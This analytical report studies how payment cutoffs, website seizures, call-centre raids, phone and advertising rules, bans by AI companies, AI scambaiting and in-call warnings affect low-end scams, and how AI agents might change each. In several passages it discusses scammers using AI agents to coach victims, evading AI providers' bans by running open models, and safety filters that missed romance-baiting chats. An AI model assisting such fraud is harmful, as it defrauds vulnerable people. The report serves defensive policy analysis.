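Complaints usually drove medicine sellers to another bank but did not make them more likely to stop selling. Software sellers were twice as likely to stop after a complaint, although with only 16 accounts, the difference could be due to chance. The last row can also include sellers who had learned to recognise the researchers and refuse their orders.

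The software sellers' messages to one another are more convincing. In late November 2011, the operators of one programme, OEMPay, told affiliates they were closing while they looked for a new bank. A forum member soon reported that all the software programmes had closed. One software company had complained about every programme and targeted each new account as it appeared, so a bank that accepted such a seller could expect trouble at once. Complaints about medicine sellers were less thorough, and the medicine trade was larger and more profitable.

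Sellers found several ways round the complaints:

- Fourteen medicine programmes telephoned buyers to check orders, and some demanded a photo of the buyer's identity card. This kept out investigators, but also customers. One affiliate said that only about 10% of orders were now going through.
- Two software programmes dropped the products of the company that was complaining, which left it with no grounds for a complaint.
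- Many sellers disguised their trade. About 10% of medicine sales carried a false merchant category in 2010, compared with nearly 70% in the last two months of the study. One software seller took payments through a Spanish car-rental agency's account.

Few programmes managed without card payments. Stefan Savage, one of the researchers, wrote in a comment on Krebs on Security (2012) that sales fell by a factor of ten when programmes switched to other payment methods, because American customers wouldn't use them. The exception, he said, was frightened people, such as ransomware victims, who would go to a supermarket to buy a prepaid voucher if they had to.

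The banks' resistance also weakened over time. By 2016, specialists were offering "bullet-proof" card processing designed to survive complaints, according to USENIX (2016). In a study of counterfeit luxury goods reported by WUSF (2016), 97% of purchases went through three large Chinese banks. The banks closed accounts when Visa complained, but the sellers returned, often to the same bank. Visa could fine a bank up to $200,000, but it had good reason not to alienate banks that gave it access to a huge market.

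Brand owners have kept up the complaints. The *RogueBlock* page of the IACC, an anti-counterfeiting trade group, reports more than 5,000 closed accounts that served over 200,000 websites. That is about 40 websites per account, so closing an account does far more damage than closing a website. The total doesn't show how many of the sellers opened another account.

### Why fake antivirus collapsed in 2011

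Fake antivirus declined in the middle of these events, but several things happened to it at once.

| 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | Starting point of a fall in fake antivirus cases among McAfee's customers, which passed 60% by early August |
| June | Visa tightens its rules for risky merchants |
| June | Police in eight countries seize servers used by fake antivirus sellers |
| 23 June | Russian police arrest Pavel Vrublevsky of the payment processor ChronoPay |
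| 2 July | BestAV, a large affiliate programme, says it can't pay affiliates in full |
| Mid-October | Web searches about two fake antivirus programs rise sharply |
| Autumn | Kaspersky counts 10,000 attempted infections a day, down from 50,000 to 60,000 in June |

The operators themselves blamed payment problems. BestAV told affiliates that large sums were stuck in banks or in processing (Krebs on Security, 2011). An affiliate typically earned $25 to $35 per sale, so one who doubted that the programme would pay had good reason to install something else on victims' computers. Losing card processing would therefore reduce infections as well as sales, which fits what the antivirus companies saw.

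Visa's campaign for brand owners probably wasn't the main cause of the collapse. The manager of a medicine programme said the first large fines came in November, months after the collapse, and were for sites selling brand-name drugs.

The ChronoPay arrest is stronger evidence that cutting off payments works. Police arrested Vrublevsky over an attack on a competitor's computers, so the timing had nothing to do with trends in fake antivirus. Fake antivirus for Apple computers vanished the next day, a researcher at the security firm Sophos told Infosecurity Magazine. But police who searched ChronoPay's offices found evidence that its employees also ran customer support for several fake antivirus programmes. The arrest therefore disrupted a payment processor, a call centre and probably a seller at once, which makes it impossible to isolate the effect of losing the processor.

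The police seizures were too small to explain the whole fall. According to the US Department of Justice, the larger of the two groups involved had sold $72 million of fake antivirus in three years, an average of $24 million a year. AV1 and AV3 had each been taking in more than $45 million a year. Even if these three sellers had made up the entire market, removing that group would have cut sales by about a fifth. The police operation also worked partly by disrupting payments, since Latvian police seized at least five bank accounts.

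Better search filters are another possible cause. CIO's *Number of Fake Antivirus Attacks Has Decreased Considerably, Researchers Say* cites a researcher at the antivirus company BitDefender who said that big news stories no longer led people to fake antivirus pages. Filters could explain a gradual loss of visitors, but not BestAV's trapped money or the sudden end of the Apple version.

Krebs on Security's *Huge Decline in Fake AV Following Credit Card Processing Shakeup* (2011) measures the fall in fake antivirus software recorded by McAfee from late May, about a month before the arrests. Some of the fall may therefore have come before any police action, though the article doesn't show how much. Also, antivirus companies count only the programs they recognise, so a switch to new versions could look like a decline.

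Loss of card processing was probably the largest cause, because it affected many programmes within weeks and their operators complained about it. But police action caused some of that loss, so the card networks were not responsible for the whole result.

The trade partly recovered. *Rogue Anti-Spyware/Anti-Virus Outbreaks Rise Again Despite Law Enforcement Crackdowns*, a post by a company that sells removal software, reports that the company's web traffic and subscriptions had risen 33% from their summer lows. Infections were still below their level in early 2011. The company suspected that some sellers had found an American payment processor. Around the same time, Kaspersky found a new affiliate programme offering $25 per sale.

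Antivirus companies disagree about the longer trend. The Sophos researcher said that activity halved from 2010 to 2011, while IT Business Edge's *Is Fake AV on the Decline?* cites another firm that saw a peak in 2011 and a 40% fall in 2012. Some gangs had moved to survey scams on Facebook, according to the BitDefender researcher, so fraud as a whole fell less than fake antivirus did.

### How victims pay now

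Bank payments accounted for the largest losses reported to the FTC in 2025, followed by cryptocurrency, while credit cards appeared in the most reports. AARP puts losses through credit cards and payment apps at $736.9 million, compared with more than $4 billion through bank transfers or cryptocurrency.

About half of the losses reported to the FTC came from investment scams, so these totals are a poor guide to low-end scams. The payment data are also incomplete. Credit cards were the most commonly reported payment method in 2024, but the 108,881 cases, according to Banking Dive, equal only about 11% of the number of people who lost money that year. Cards probably matter more in low-end scams than their share of losses suggests, because $50 for useless software is an ordinary card purchase.

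A victim's chance of getting money back depends on who controls it after the payment.

| Payment | Who can return or stop the money | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card | The victim's bank, through a chargeback | Often months |
| Bank transfer | The receiving bank, if the money is still there | Often hours or days |
| Bitcoin | Nobody can reverse it, but an exchange can freeze coins that reach a customer's account | Until the scammer cashes out |
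| Stablecoin | The issuer, by freezing the coins | Until the scammer exchanges them |

A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency whose issuer tries to keep its value equal to that of an ordinary currency, usually the dollar. Most large issuers can freeze coins at a particular address, which makes stablecoins easier to control than bitcoin.

If a merchant disappears, its acquiring bank has to cover any chargebacks, so the bank has a reason to check merchants in advance. A bank that holds a money mule's account has traditionally had no such liability, so when the mule withdraws the money, the victim bears the loss.

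### Making banks pay

Britain has tried to give banks a similar incentive. Since October 2024, they have had to reimburse most people whom a scammer tricks into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, so a receiving bank loses money when one of its customers acts as a mule.

Banks have less incentive to stop small scams, because they can deduct up to £100 from each claim. A victim who transfers £300 for a fake repair may get £200 back, with the sending and receiving banks paying £100 each. A victim who loses £80 may get nothing. If ten victims each sent £300 to the same mule, the receiving bank would owe £1,000, which justifies some checks on new accounts but not a long investigation.

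Reimbursing victims takes nothing from the scammer unless the bank also stops the payment or closes the account, so the share of victims who get their money back doesn't measure whether the reimbursement rule prevents fraud. Better measures would be the number of payments a mule account receives before it closes and the number of people who lose less than £1,000. Fraud that moved to cards, cryptocurrency or foreign transfers would also have to be subtracted from any fall in domestic transfer fraud.

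AI agents could undermine the rule by helping criminals open mule accounts with forged documents, or by writing false claims for people who pretend to be victims. Both are plausible, but they would raise banks' costs as well as criminals' profits, which would give banks more reason to tighten their checks.

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, spreads responsibility more widely. It allows the government to require banks, telecom companies and digital platforms to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, with large fines for those that don't. Victims can seek compensation from a company that failed in its duties, but have no automatic right to it. Reported losses in Australia had already fallen in 2024, before the law passed.

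For low-end scams, the Australian approach has one advantage over reimbursement: a telecom company or platform that notices a thousand $50 frauds can act on the pattern, even when no single claim would be worth a bank's time. An agent that varies its messages could make the pattern harder to see, but the victims' money would still go to a limited number of accounts.

### Controls on cryptocurrency

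Cryptocurrency kiosks are machines that convert cash into cryptocurrency and send it to any address, so a frightened person with no cryptocurrency account can still pay a scammer. Losses through kiosks rose from $246 million in 2024 to $389 million in 2025, according to the FBI figures in CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026). The average loss per complaint rose from about $23,000 to just under $30,000.

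California has limited kiosk transactions to $1,000 per customer a day since 2024, and other states have also passed limits. The national rise combines states with and without limits, so it doesn't prove that the limits fail. A fair test would compare the two groups before and after the limits began.

Even an effective daily limit on kiosk payments would do little against low-end scams. At $1,000 a day, the average kiosk victim would need a month to lose $30,000, which gives relatives and banks time to intervene. But someone could still pay $300 for a fake repair in one visit. Delaying the transfer of coins, or refunding new customers who report fraud, would do more than a cap to protect people who lose small sums.

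An AI agent could weaken a payment cap by staying in touch with a victim through a month of daily visits. A person could do the same, so using an agent matters mainly when the expected payment is too small to justify a person's time.

Freezing stablecoins is also poorly suited to low-end scams, because someone has to report the theft, trace the coins and persuade the issuer to act, which is a lot of work for $300. The effort becomes worthwhile when a scammer gathers many small payments at one address. Criminals can avoid a freeze by moving coins quickly through many addresses, but ordinary software could do that long before language models existed, so AI agents add little.

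Laundering marketplaces are closer to the card accounts of 2011, because many scams share them. The best known was Huione Guarantee, a Cambodian-run market on the messaging service Telegram where merchants offered to launder scammers' money. Telegram removed its channels in May 2025, and the US Treasury later cut the market's parent group off from American banks. Many merchants moved to a rival market, Tudou Guarantee, much as the medicine sellers found other banks after losing their accounts. Opening a Telegram channel takes less time than getting a card account, so closing one market would probably cause an even shorter interruption.

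### Would AI agents make accounts plentiful?

If agents could open accounts faster than banks closed them, cutting off payments would stop working. A scammer's cost per payment depends on how long each account lasts as well as what it costs:

**account cost per payment = (price of a new account + money frozen at closure) ÷ payments received before closure**

Suppose each victim pays $300 and the bank freezes the last payment when it closes the account. The table shows the cost per payment if forged documents cut the price of an account from $200 to $50. All the numbers are invented.

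| Payments before closure, including the frozen one | Account costs $200 | Account costs $50 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $250 | $175 |
| 5 | $100 | $70 |
| 10 | $50 | $35 |

If accounts become 75% cheaper, a scammer's cost per payment falls by only 30%, from $50 to $35, because scammers lose more to frozen money than they spend on accounts. If banks responded by closing accounts after five payments instead of ten, the cost would rise to $70. Freezing money quickly therefore matters more than keeping accounts expensive, especially against low-end scams, which need many payments, whereas a criminal who expects $40,000 from one victim can afford to use an account once.

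There is little direct evidence that agents can get past banks' checks. None of the 2024 agent tests included an attempt to open an account under a false name. Forged documents may also be a smaller part of the problem than they seem, because a money mule who lends out a genuine account passes the identity check with their own documents.

Coaching is the more immediate threat. Some of the costliest scams of 2025 began with fake bank security alerts and ended with victims moving money to "protect" it, according to Digital Watch's *US FTC reveals record losses from imposter scams in 2025*. A victim who believes the caller works for the bank may ignore the bank's real warning. Human scammers already use this method, and at late-2026 prices, replacing an Indian call-centre worker with an AI agent would save little.

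Warnings can still work against an automated caller. In the ViKing phone experiment, the strongest advance warning more than halved the share of people who disclosed secrets. Unlike a scammer, however, the system didn't prepare people to dismiss a warning. Holding a suspicious payment for a day is safer than relying on the customer to read a message, because persuading the customer doesn't shorten the delay.

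Agents could also help investigators. *Priceless* had to buy something to identify an account, and its 676 attempts required fresh cards, phone numbers and addresses. But a scammer who wants a bank transfer has to tell the victim which account to send it to. An agent posing as a victim could therefore collect the account number for the price of a phone call, about $2 at most. Banks could use these numbers to freeze accounts before real victims paid, if they acted within hours and checked for false accusations.

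### How much of the 2011 result would carry over

Cutting off card payments would still hurt scams that sell worthless software or repairs. Restoro and Reimage relied on an established processor this decade, and AI agents can't create an acquiring bank or remove its liability for chargebacks. A campaign would have to follow the software company's example and pursue every new account, because sellers mostly move to another bank after scattered closures. Companies that scammers impersonate, such as Microsoft, have the motive and the evidence to complain.

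Tech-support scams in general are unlikely to see a repeat of 2011's steep fall in sales. In Savage's account, sellers who could no longer take cards lost nine tenths of their sales because customers didn't know how to pay in other ways. Many people now use instant transfers and payment apps every day, and scammers can direct the rest to a kiosk. Some would still refuse, so losing cards should reduce the number of victims, but probably by much less than nine tenths.

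Bank transfers are now the best place to cut off payments to scammers, because a bank can see the payments arriving and can be made to share the loss. This would work against low-end scams only if banks froze accounts after a few small payments instead of waiting for a large one. Cryptocurrency payments are harder to control, except where victims buy the currency and criminals cash it out. In both cases, AI agents seem likely to weaken payment controls less than the move away from cards already has.

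## Would seizures, arrests and controls on phones, ads and AI services still work?

Payment controls act on the last stage of a scam. Police, phone companies, advertising platforms and AI companies can act earlier, against the websites, staff and services scammers use to find and talk to people. Some of those targets disappear when AI agents do the talking, while others become more important.

### Seizing websites

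The best measurements of website seizures come from another low-end crime, the sale of denial-of-service attacks. Websites called booters sell these attacks, which flood a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Subscriptions start at a few dollars a month, and many customers are young people who want to disconnect an opponent in an online game.

The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre counts the attacks using decoy servers that attackers mistake for machines they can exploit. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used these counts to estimate how far attacks fell below their usual trend after events between 2016 and 2018. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied the next big police campaign with a similar method and three more datasets. The last column of the table multiplies the size of each fall by its length.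 For example, a 30% fall lasting 13 weeks is equivalent to stopping all attacks for 3.9 weeks.

| Event | Fall in attacks | Length | Weeks' worth of attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016: Hack Forums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| December 2017: sentencing in the case of vDOS, a booter | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| April 2018: police take down Webstresser, another booter | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
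| October 2018: sentencing over Mirai, a botnet, and other actions | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
| December 2018: FBI seizes 15 booter domains | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |
| December 2022: police seize 49 booter domains | 20–40% | about 6 weeks | 1.2–2.4 |
| May 2023: police seize 13 more domains | no clear effect | – | – |

By this measure, closing a place to advertise was the most effective action. The first five rows probably give too favourable a picture, because Collier and colleagues looked for significant falls in the data and then matched them to events, so an action that had no effect would not appear. The fall in December 2022 also overlapped with Christmas, when attacks often decline anyway, so Vu and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper limit. They also estimate that recovery after the 2018 seizures took about six weeks, shorter than the original estimate of ten. *DDoS Hide & Seek*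 (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) measured traffic at internet providers and an exchange point instead, and also found only a temporary reduction after the 2018 seizures.

Police seized 48 booters, sites that sell denial-of-service attacks, in December 2022, and 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 seized in May 2023 returned. The revived sites had 80% to 90% fewer visitors than before, but total attacks recovered. Two booters that accounted for more than half of self-reported attacks had survived both rounds of seizures, and small new ones made up for the lost attacks.

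A scam website would lose much less from a seizure than a booter did. Booters lost visitors because their customers had to find the new address. A scam victim usually visits once, after clicking an advertisement, so the scammer only has to point the advertisement at a new page. Tech-support scammers already replaced many of their pages within days. AI agents could build replacements faster, but even in the first wave, booter operators typically had a working site within eight hours of registering a new domain. Seizing the pages that victims see would therefore achieve little, with or without AI.

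Sites that sell scam kits or automated calling services are better targets. Like booters, they need repeat customers who trust them, and seizing one site can disrupt many scams. Operation Cronos damaged LockBit partly in this way.

Police have also tried to discourage customers. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning people searching for booters that attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while those on American targets kept rising. The advertisements cost only a few thousand pounds, according to Vu and colleagues, but growth resumed after they ended. In April 2026, police in 21 countries sent more than 75,000 warnings to suspected booter users, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026). Such warnings are less promising for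 buyers of scam kits, because many booter users believed they were acting legally, while few people who set out to sell fake repairs can believe that.

Even a short interruption can be useful at the right time. *Taking Down Booters*, by Cambridge researchers on Light Blue Touchpaper, cites school holidays and Christmas, when attacks are more common. For scammers who pose as tax officials, the equivalent would be the weeks before a filing deadline.

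### Raids on call centres and scam compounds

One raid in India had a much larger immediate effect than any of the booter seizures. On 5 October 2016, police in Thane, near Mumbai, raided call centres whose workers posed as American tax officials and threatened people with arrest. They arrested 70 suspects and detained hundreds of other workers for questioning. The centres employed more than 700 people, according to CNW's *Impact of arrests in India, in relation to the CRA scam* (2016).

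Canadians had been receiving almost identical calls about their own taxes. Complaints about them to the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre fell 93%, from 358 in the week of the raid to 25 the following week, according to Abbotsford News' *Raid on call centre in India puts brakes on CRA tax scam*. In the United States, tax scam reports to the Better Business Bureau fell from about 200 a week to 11, according to the tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes.

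The two counts come from different organisations in different countries, so a coincidence is unlikely. They also suggest that a few call centres had made most of the calls. But both cover only the first week, when other call centres may have paused to see what police would do. Later that month, American prosecutors announced charges against 56 people and five Indian call centres after a three-year investigation, according to TIGTA's *Inspector General Comments on Indictment of Alleged IRS Phone Fraud Scammers* (2016). Any longer decline could therefore have come from the charges as well as the raid. Government impersonation fraud continued after both, and the FBI still received roughly 30,000 complaints about it in 2025.

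Action against the compounds in Southeast Asia has had no comparable effect on reported losses. In February 2025, Thailand cut electricity, fuel and internet connections to parts of Myanmar near the border, and armed groups there released about 7,000 people from compounds. In October, Myanmar's army raided KK Park, one of the best-known compounds. That month, American prosecutors accused the chairman of Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, of running scam compounds and moved to confiscate about $15 billion in bitcoin from him. Investment fraud losses reported to the FBI still rose from $6.6 billion in 2024 to $8.6 billion in 2025.

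Annual totals are a crude test of these actions, because two came late in the year and victims often complain months after they pay. Losses might also have risen faster without the actions. The compounds are also harder to suppress than the call centres in Thane because they are numerous, some have armed protection, and operators can move workers to another site. They mostly run high-value fraud, so closing them might have little effect on sales of $291 repairs.

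With AI agents, scammers might not need much of what police found in Thane. If call-centre workers spend half their time on the phone, 350 AI agents talking at once could replace 700 people. OpenAI allows a single large customer to run more than that. A few organisers could then run the scam from almost anywhere, without a building full of staff for neighbours to notice or former employees to report.

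The organisers would still be exposed, because they need accounts with phone, advertising and AI companies, and people who receive and launder the money. They would also have servers full of recorded conversations. Researchers reconstructed the finances of three fake antivirus businesses from such servers, so a seizure could give police better evidence than the phone equipment in a call centre. But seizing the servers wouldn't stop the scam for long if the organisers were still free. They could restart their agents on another machine within hours, whereas after a raid on a call centre they have to hire and train new staff.

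Raids will probably remain useful for some years, because an Indian worker costs little more than a voice agent at late-2026 prices and many call centres have no urgent reason to automate. Against automated scams, police would need to identify and arrest the organisers, which takes longer and often depends on cooperation from the country where they live.

### Phone numbers and advertisements

In the earlier estimate for a phone scam, incoming calls made up about half the cost of a sale, and AI agents don't make those calls cheaper. If controls on advertisements and phone numbers raised the price of a call from $10 to $25, the scam would lose money even with free labour, unless agents also persuaded more of the callers to pay.

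The Hack Forums result offers some support for targeting advertisements. Closing the booter section made booters harder for beginners to find, and attacks stayed lower for 13 weeks even though the closure removed no booters. But scammers have more places to advertise, since they can buy space from search engines, social networks and disreputable advertising networks.

Many phone rules apply only to calls that scammers make. Since 2021, large American carriers have had to sign calls digitally so that other carriers can check the caller's number. In 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, ruled that calls with AI-generated voices count as robocalls, which generally require consent. In August 2025, the FCC removed more than 1,200 phone companies from a database of approved providers, so other carriers had to refuse their calls. The number of removals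 doesn't measure how many people avoided losing money.

These rules should make automated cold calls more expensive. They do little about fake virus warnings, because the victim dials the number and the call looks genuine to the carrier. To stop those scams, companies that supply phone numbers have to check their customers and cut off a number soon after the first complaints. Regulators could have enforced this fairly easily for the scams that spread through malicious advertising, because a few companies supplied most of the numbers.

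How quickly a scammer replaces a blocked number matters more than the number's price. If a number costs $5 and receives 200 calls before a carrier blocks it, it adds 2.5 cents to the cost of each call. Blocking it after 20 calls would raise that to 25 cents. But if the scammer keeps paying for an advertisement that displays a dead number, each lost call costs $10. An agent could limit that loss by detecting the failure and changing the number within minutes, though it would still need a supply of working numbers.

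Advertising platforms have the opposite incentive, because scammers pay them. In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal Meta documents that projected about 10% of the company's 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta called that estimate rough and too broad. According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only when its systems estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud, and it charged suspected scammers higher prices. Those prices make it more expensive to reach victims, but Meta earns more from each scammer who keeps paying.

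The European Union has tried to change that incentive. Under an agreement its lawmakers reached in November 2025, a platform that knows about fraudulent content and fails to remove it can owe money to banks that have refunded the victims. Australia's framework also places duties on platforms. But rules that depend on reports are less effective against small scams, because people who lose $50 seldom report it.

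Checking advertisers before their first advertisement appears would avoid that problem. AI agents can keep producing new advertisements and websites, but each new advertiser would need another verified identity and payment method. Scammers could still borrow or steal those, as they do with bank accounts. A good test would be to compare the price of scam calls, and losses below $1,000, before and after a country introduced such checks. The test should also cover neighbouring countries, since scammers could move their advertising there. Automation should weaken advertising controls less than the other older measures, as long as platforms have a financial reason to enforce those controls.

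### Bans by AI companies

A company that hosts a model can see what its customers send, how they pay and how much they use the model. If an entire scam runs on its service, the company can find the instructions, conversations and payment requests in one place. A voice company can also notice hundreds of calls with the same pitch.

Most scammers now use AI in a way that is harder to detect, because a scam worker who asks a chatbot to translate a friendly message looks like any other customer. In the same study as the week-long chat trial, popular safety filters were tested on romance-baiting conversations and flagged none of them. Greater automation should therefore make scammers easier for AI companies to recognise, at least if the companies examine whole accounts instead of single messages.

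Banning an AI company's customer also has more effect when many scammers depend on that customer. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users was using Anthropic's AI models to write messages for romance scams. Closing one account could interrupt all of those users. Voice companies' checks against cloning someone's voice without consent are less relevant to tech-support fraud, because the victim has never heard the supposed technician before.

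Bans can raise a scammer's costs only up to the price of the next best option. Suppose a new account with an AI company costs $20 to arrange and the company closes it after 50 calls. The ban then adds 40 cents to each call. A 22-minute call otherwise costs $1.54, at 6 cents a minute for the agent and 1 cent a minute for the phone line, so the ban raises the cost by about a quarter. If bans came much faster, the scammer would do better to switch to a model that anyone can download and run without supervision.

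An experiment in which AI posed as scam victims shows how cheaply a model can hold long conversations. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, CHATTERBOX, which exchanged text messages with suspected scammers. It used Kimi K2, an openly downloadable model, through a hosting company. The model cost $72.61 in a month of use. Help Net Security's *The long conversations that reveal how scammers work* reports that the system talked to 568 scammer accounts in seven weeks. If the monthly cost stayed the same, the model cost about 21 cents per conversation, although people also had to approve the early messages.

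A scammer could have conversations of the same length for a similar price. Phone scams are harder to run this way because they also need fast speech software, though some of that can be downloaded too. If downloadable models trail the leading ones by six to 12 months, as Wesselink and colleagues assume, bans mainly delay scammers' access to new abilities. Bans should work best against beginners, who depend on ready-made services and may not know how to run a model themselves.

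### AI that poses as the victim

*Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) reports the largest test of AI scambaiting, in which a model poses as the victim. For five months, a system based on ChatGPT emailed 2,638 addresses that scammers had used and tried to get the scammers to name a bank account or cryptocurrency wallet for payment. Siadati works for Cybera, which specialises in intelligence on such accounts.

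Scammers replied in 1,285 cases and gave payment details in 466, which is 18% of the addresses and 36% of those who replied. The paper gives the second rate as 32%, apparently because it divides by 1,468, the number of addresses left after subtracting 1,170 counted as unresponsive. Half of the successful conversations produced payment details within 3.3 days, and the median number of messages was eight.

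A person reviewed every message before it was sent, even in the part of the trial that the paper calls "LLM-only". In the other part, reviewers could also edit the suggested messages, but they left 69% unchanged. The system therefore saved people most of the writing, but they still had to supervise it. The operators passed the accounts to banks, but the paper doesn't report how many accounts the banks closed or how many payments they stopped. Some of the 466 scammers may also have named the same account.

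Spokoyny and colleagues found that slower scams reveal much less. Cryptocurrency addresses appeared in only 2.9% of CHATTERBOX's conversations, typically after more than 70 messages. To test whether their target was real, scammers asked for a selfie in 20% of conversations, and some used "alaye", a code word Nigerian scammers use to recognise one another. CHATTERBOX replied by asking what it meant. The researchers deliberately left out tech-support scams, in which the request for money comes quickly. Account details should be easier to get from those scams, but the baiter would need a convincing voice and a computer for the scammer to inspect.

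#### Why wasted time matters less

Wasting a scammer's time does less damage when conversation is cheap. The table shows how many 22-minute calls from baiters would wipe out the profit on one sale. It uses the earlier middle estimate for a phone scam, in which the scammer needs ten genuine callers for each $291 sale and pays $10 for each genuine call. In the last column, the scammer also pays $10 for each baiter's call.

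| Who answers | Cost of answering one baiter | Baiters needed per sale | Baiters needed if their calls also cost $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker at $3 an hour | $2.42 | 39 | 8 |
| Agent at 6 cents a minute | $1.54 | 69 | 9 |
| Agent at 2 cents a minute | $0.66 | 176 | 11 |

As answering calls gets cheaper for scammers, the number of baiters needed rises more than fourfold. Baiters who call through paid advertisements would do far more damage, because the scammer pays $10 for each of those calls, and the damage would hardly depend on whether a person or an AI answered. But the $10 would go to whoever sold the call, who may be part of the fraud.

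The defender would also have to spend money. With an AI baiter that costs $1.54 per call, it would spend about $60 to eliminate the $95 profit a call centre makes from one sale. If the scammer used an agent at the same price, the defender would have to spend as much as the scammer's whole profit, about $106 per sale. That is less than the $291 each victim loses, but somebody would have to keep paying it for as long as the scammer stayed in business.

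#### A model of agents against agents

Satyam, Siadati and colleagues (2026), in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*, use game theory to ask what happens when both sides automate. In their model, a scammer talks to someone who may be a victim or an AI baiter and looks for signs of which it is. If p is the scammer's current belief that the person is a victim, each new sign changes it by Bayes' rule:

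**new p = P(sign | victim)·p ÷ [P(sign | victim)·p + P(sign | baiter)·(1 − p)]**

Suppose the scammer is 70% sure that the person is a victim, then sees a sign that is twice as common among baiters as among victims. The scammer's confidence falls to 54%. At each turn, the scammer can continue, probe for inconsistencies, give up or ask for payment. The scammer gains 100 points if a victim pays, loses 5 for each turn with a baiter and loses 20 for giving up.

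In simulations, scamming becomes unprofitable once baiters make up 55% to 60% of the people the scammer talks to. Baiters discover the most accounts at a lower share, about 45%, because scammers who expect many baiters abandon conversations sooner. A defender who wants to make scamming unprofitable would therefore choose a larger share of baiters than one who wants to collect accounts.

These results come from a simulation that based some values, such as how often scammers reply, on the email trial and assumed most of the others. The 55% to 60% threshold is probably too low for a phone scam. Ten turns with a baiter cost the model's scammer half the value of a payment, whereas a wasted 22-minute call costs a real call centre about 1% of what it keeps from a sale. In the table above, baiters would have to make up about 80% of calls to a centre with human staff if their calls were free to the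 scammer. The model also leaves out ordinary people who waste a scammer's time without meaning to, who make up most of the callers in a typical scam.

The most interesting simulation makes each turn cheaper for the scammer, as AI agents would.

| Scammer's cost per turn | Conversations abandoned | Baiters who obtain an account | Scammer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 14.0% | 21.8% | 29.3 points |
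| Half | 6.1% | 24.6% | 31.3 points |
| A quarter | 0% | 36.8% | 33.7 points |
| An eighth | 0% | 32.1% | 40.1 points |

When conversation costs scammers less, they make more money but also become more patient, so more baiters reach the stage at which the scammer reveals an account. Wasting scammers' time therefore becomes less effective, but baiting can yield more intelligence.

That advantage depends on baiters remaining convincing. If scammers in the model become perfect at telling baiters from victims and baiters don't improve, the share of baiters who obtain an account falls from 22.9% to 2.4%. Satyam and colleagues conclude that defenders gain when both sides improve "at the same pace". But their comparison starts with defenders ahead, for example with baiters' skill at 0.75 and scammers' detection at 0.5. Nobody has a common scale for the two abilities, so we can't use the model to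 determine who would win a real contest.

The scammer in the model starts with 50 accounts and can't replace them. Every simulated campaign therefore ends when the accounts run out, which took 681 conversations in one baseline run. At the model's baseline rates, victims would have made about 260 payments by then, or roughly five for every account lost. Real scammers would buy more accounts, so baiting would make their business more expensive but wouldn't end it.

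This damage is harder for an AI agent to avoid. If one baiting call in three produced an account number, the calls would cost less than $5 per account. In the earlier invented example, losing an account cost the scammer $500, including a frozen payment. The gain would disappear if banks took days to act or if many baiters reported the same account. Scammers could also ask for a small card payment before revealing a bank account. This would screen out baiters who can't pay, but it would also put off some victims.

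### Warnings during the call

A scam victim may need help within minutes, and software on a phone could listen to the call and warn them before they pay. *SCRIPTMIND* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 98 people who listened to a simulated call from a fake prosecutor, a common scam in South Korea. One group received no warning, another received a single AI warning when the caller asked about their finances, and the third received repeated warnings that predicted what the scammer would say next.

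Participants rated their suspicion at five stages. The differences were statistically significant only at the last two.

| Average suspicion | No warning | Single warning | Repeated predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller asks for financial information | 5.23 | 6.00 | 6.27 |
| Caller announces a summons | 4.43 | 5.63 | 5.73 |

The single warning did almost as well as the repeated predictions, so a simple system might provide most of the benefit. Even these differences would not be significant after a strict correction for testing five stages (p = 0.039 and 0.024). The trial suggests that warnings increase suspicion, although the researchers had already told everyone that the caller might be a scammer. Nobody had money at stake, so the trial does not show that warnings stop people from paying.

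False alarms are a more practical obstacle. The best of the researchers' models classified 98% of the test conversations correctly, and false positives made up about 1% of the total. If half of the test conversations were harmless, as in the full dataset, the model wrongly flagged about 2% of the harmless ones. If one call in 1,000 were a scam in everyday use, the software would raise about 20 false alarms for each scam it caught, and people would soon ignore it. It would do better if it checked only calls in which a stranger asked for money or remote access.

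AI agents could also make scams harder to recognise by changing the script for every victim. The researchers trained their models on 571 real phone scams, whose callers tended to follow the same sequence. An agent could depart from that sequence, but it would still have to ask for payment eventually. Tech-support scammers typically talked for about 15 minutes before naming a price, which would give the software time to listen and interrupt.
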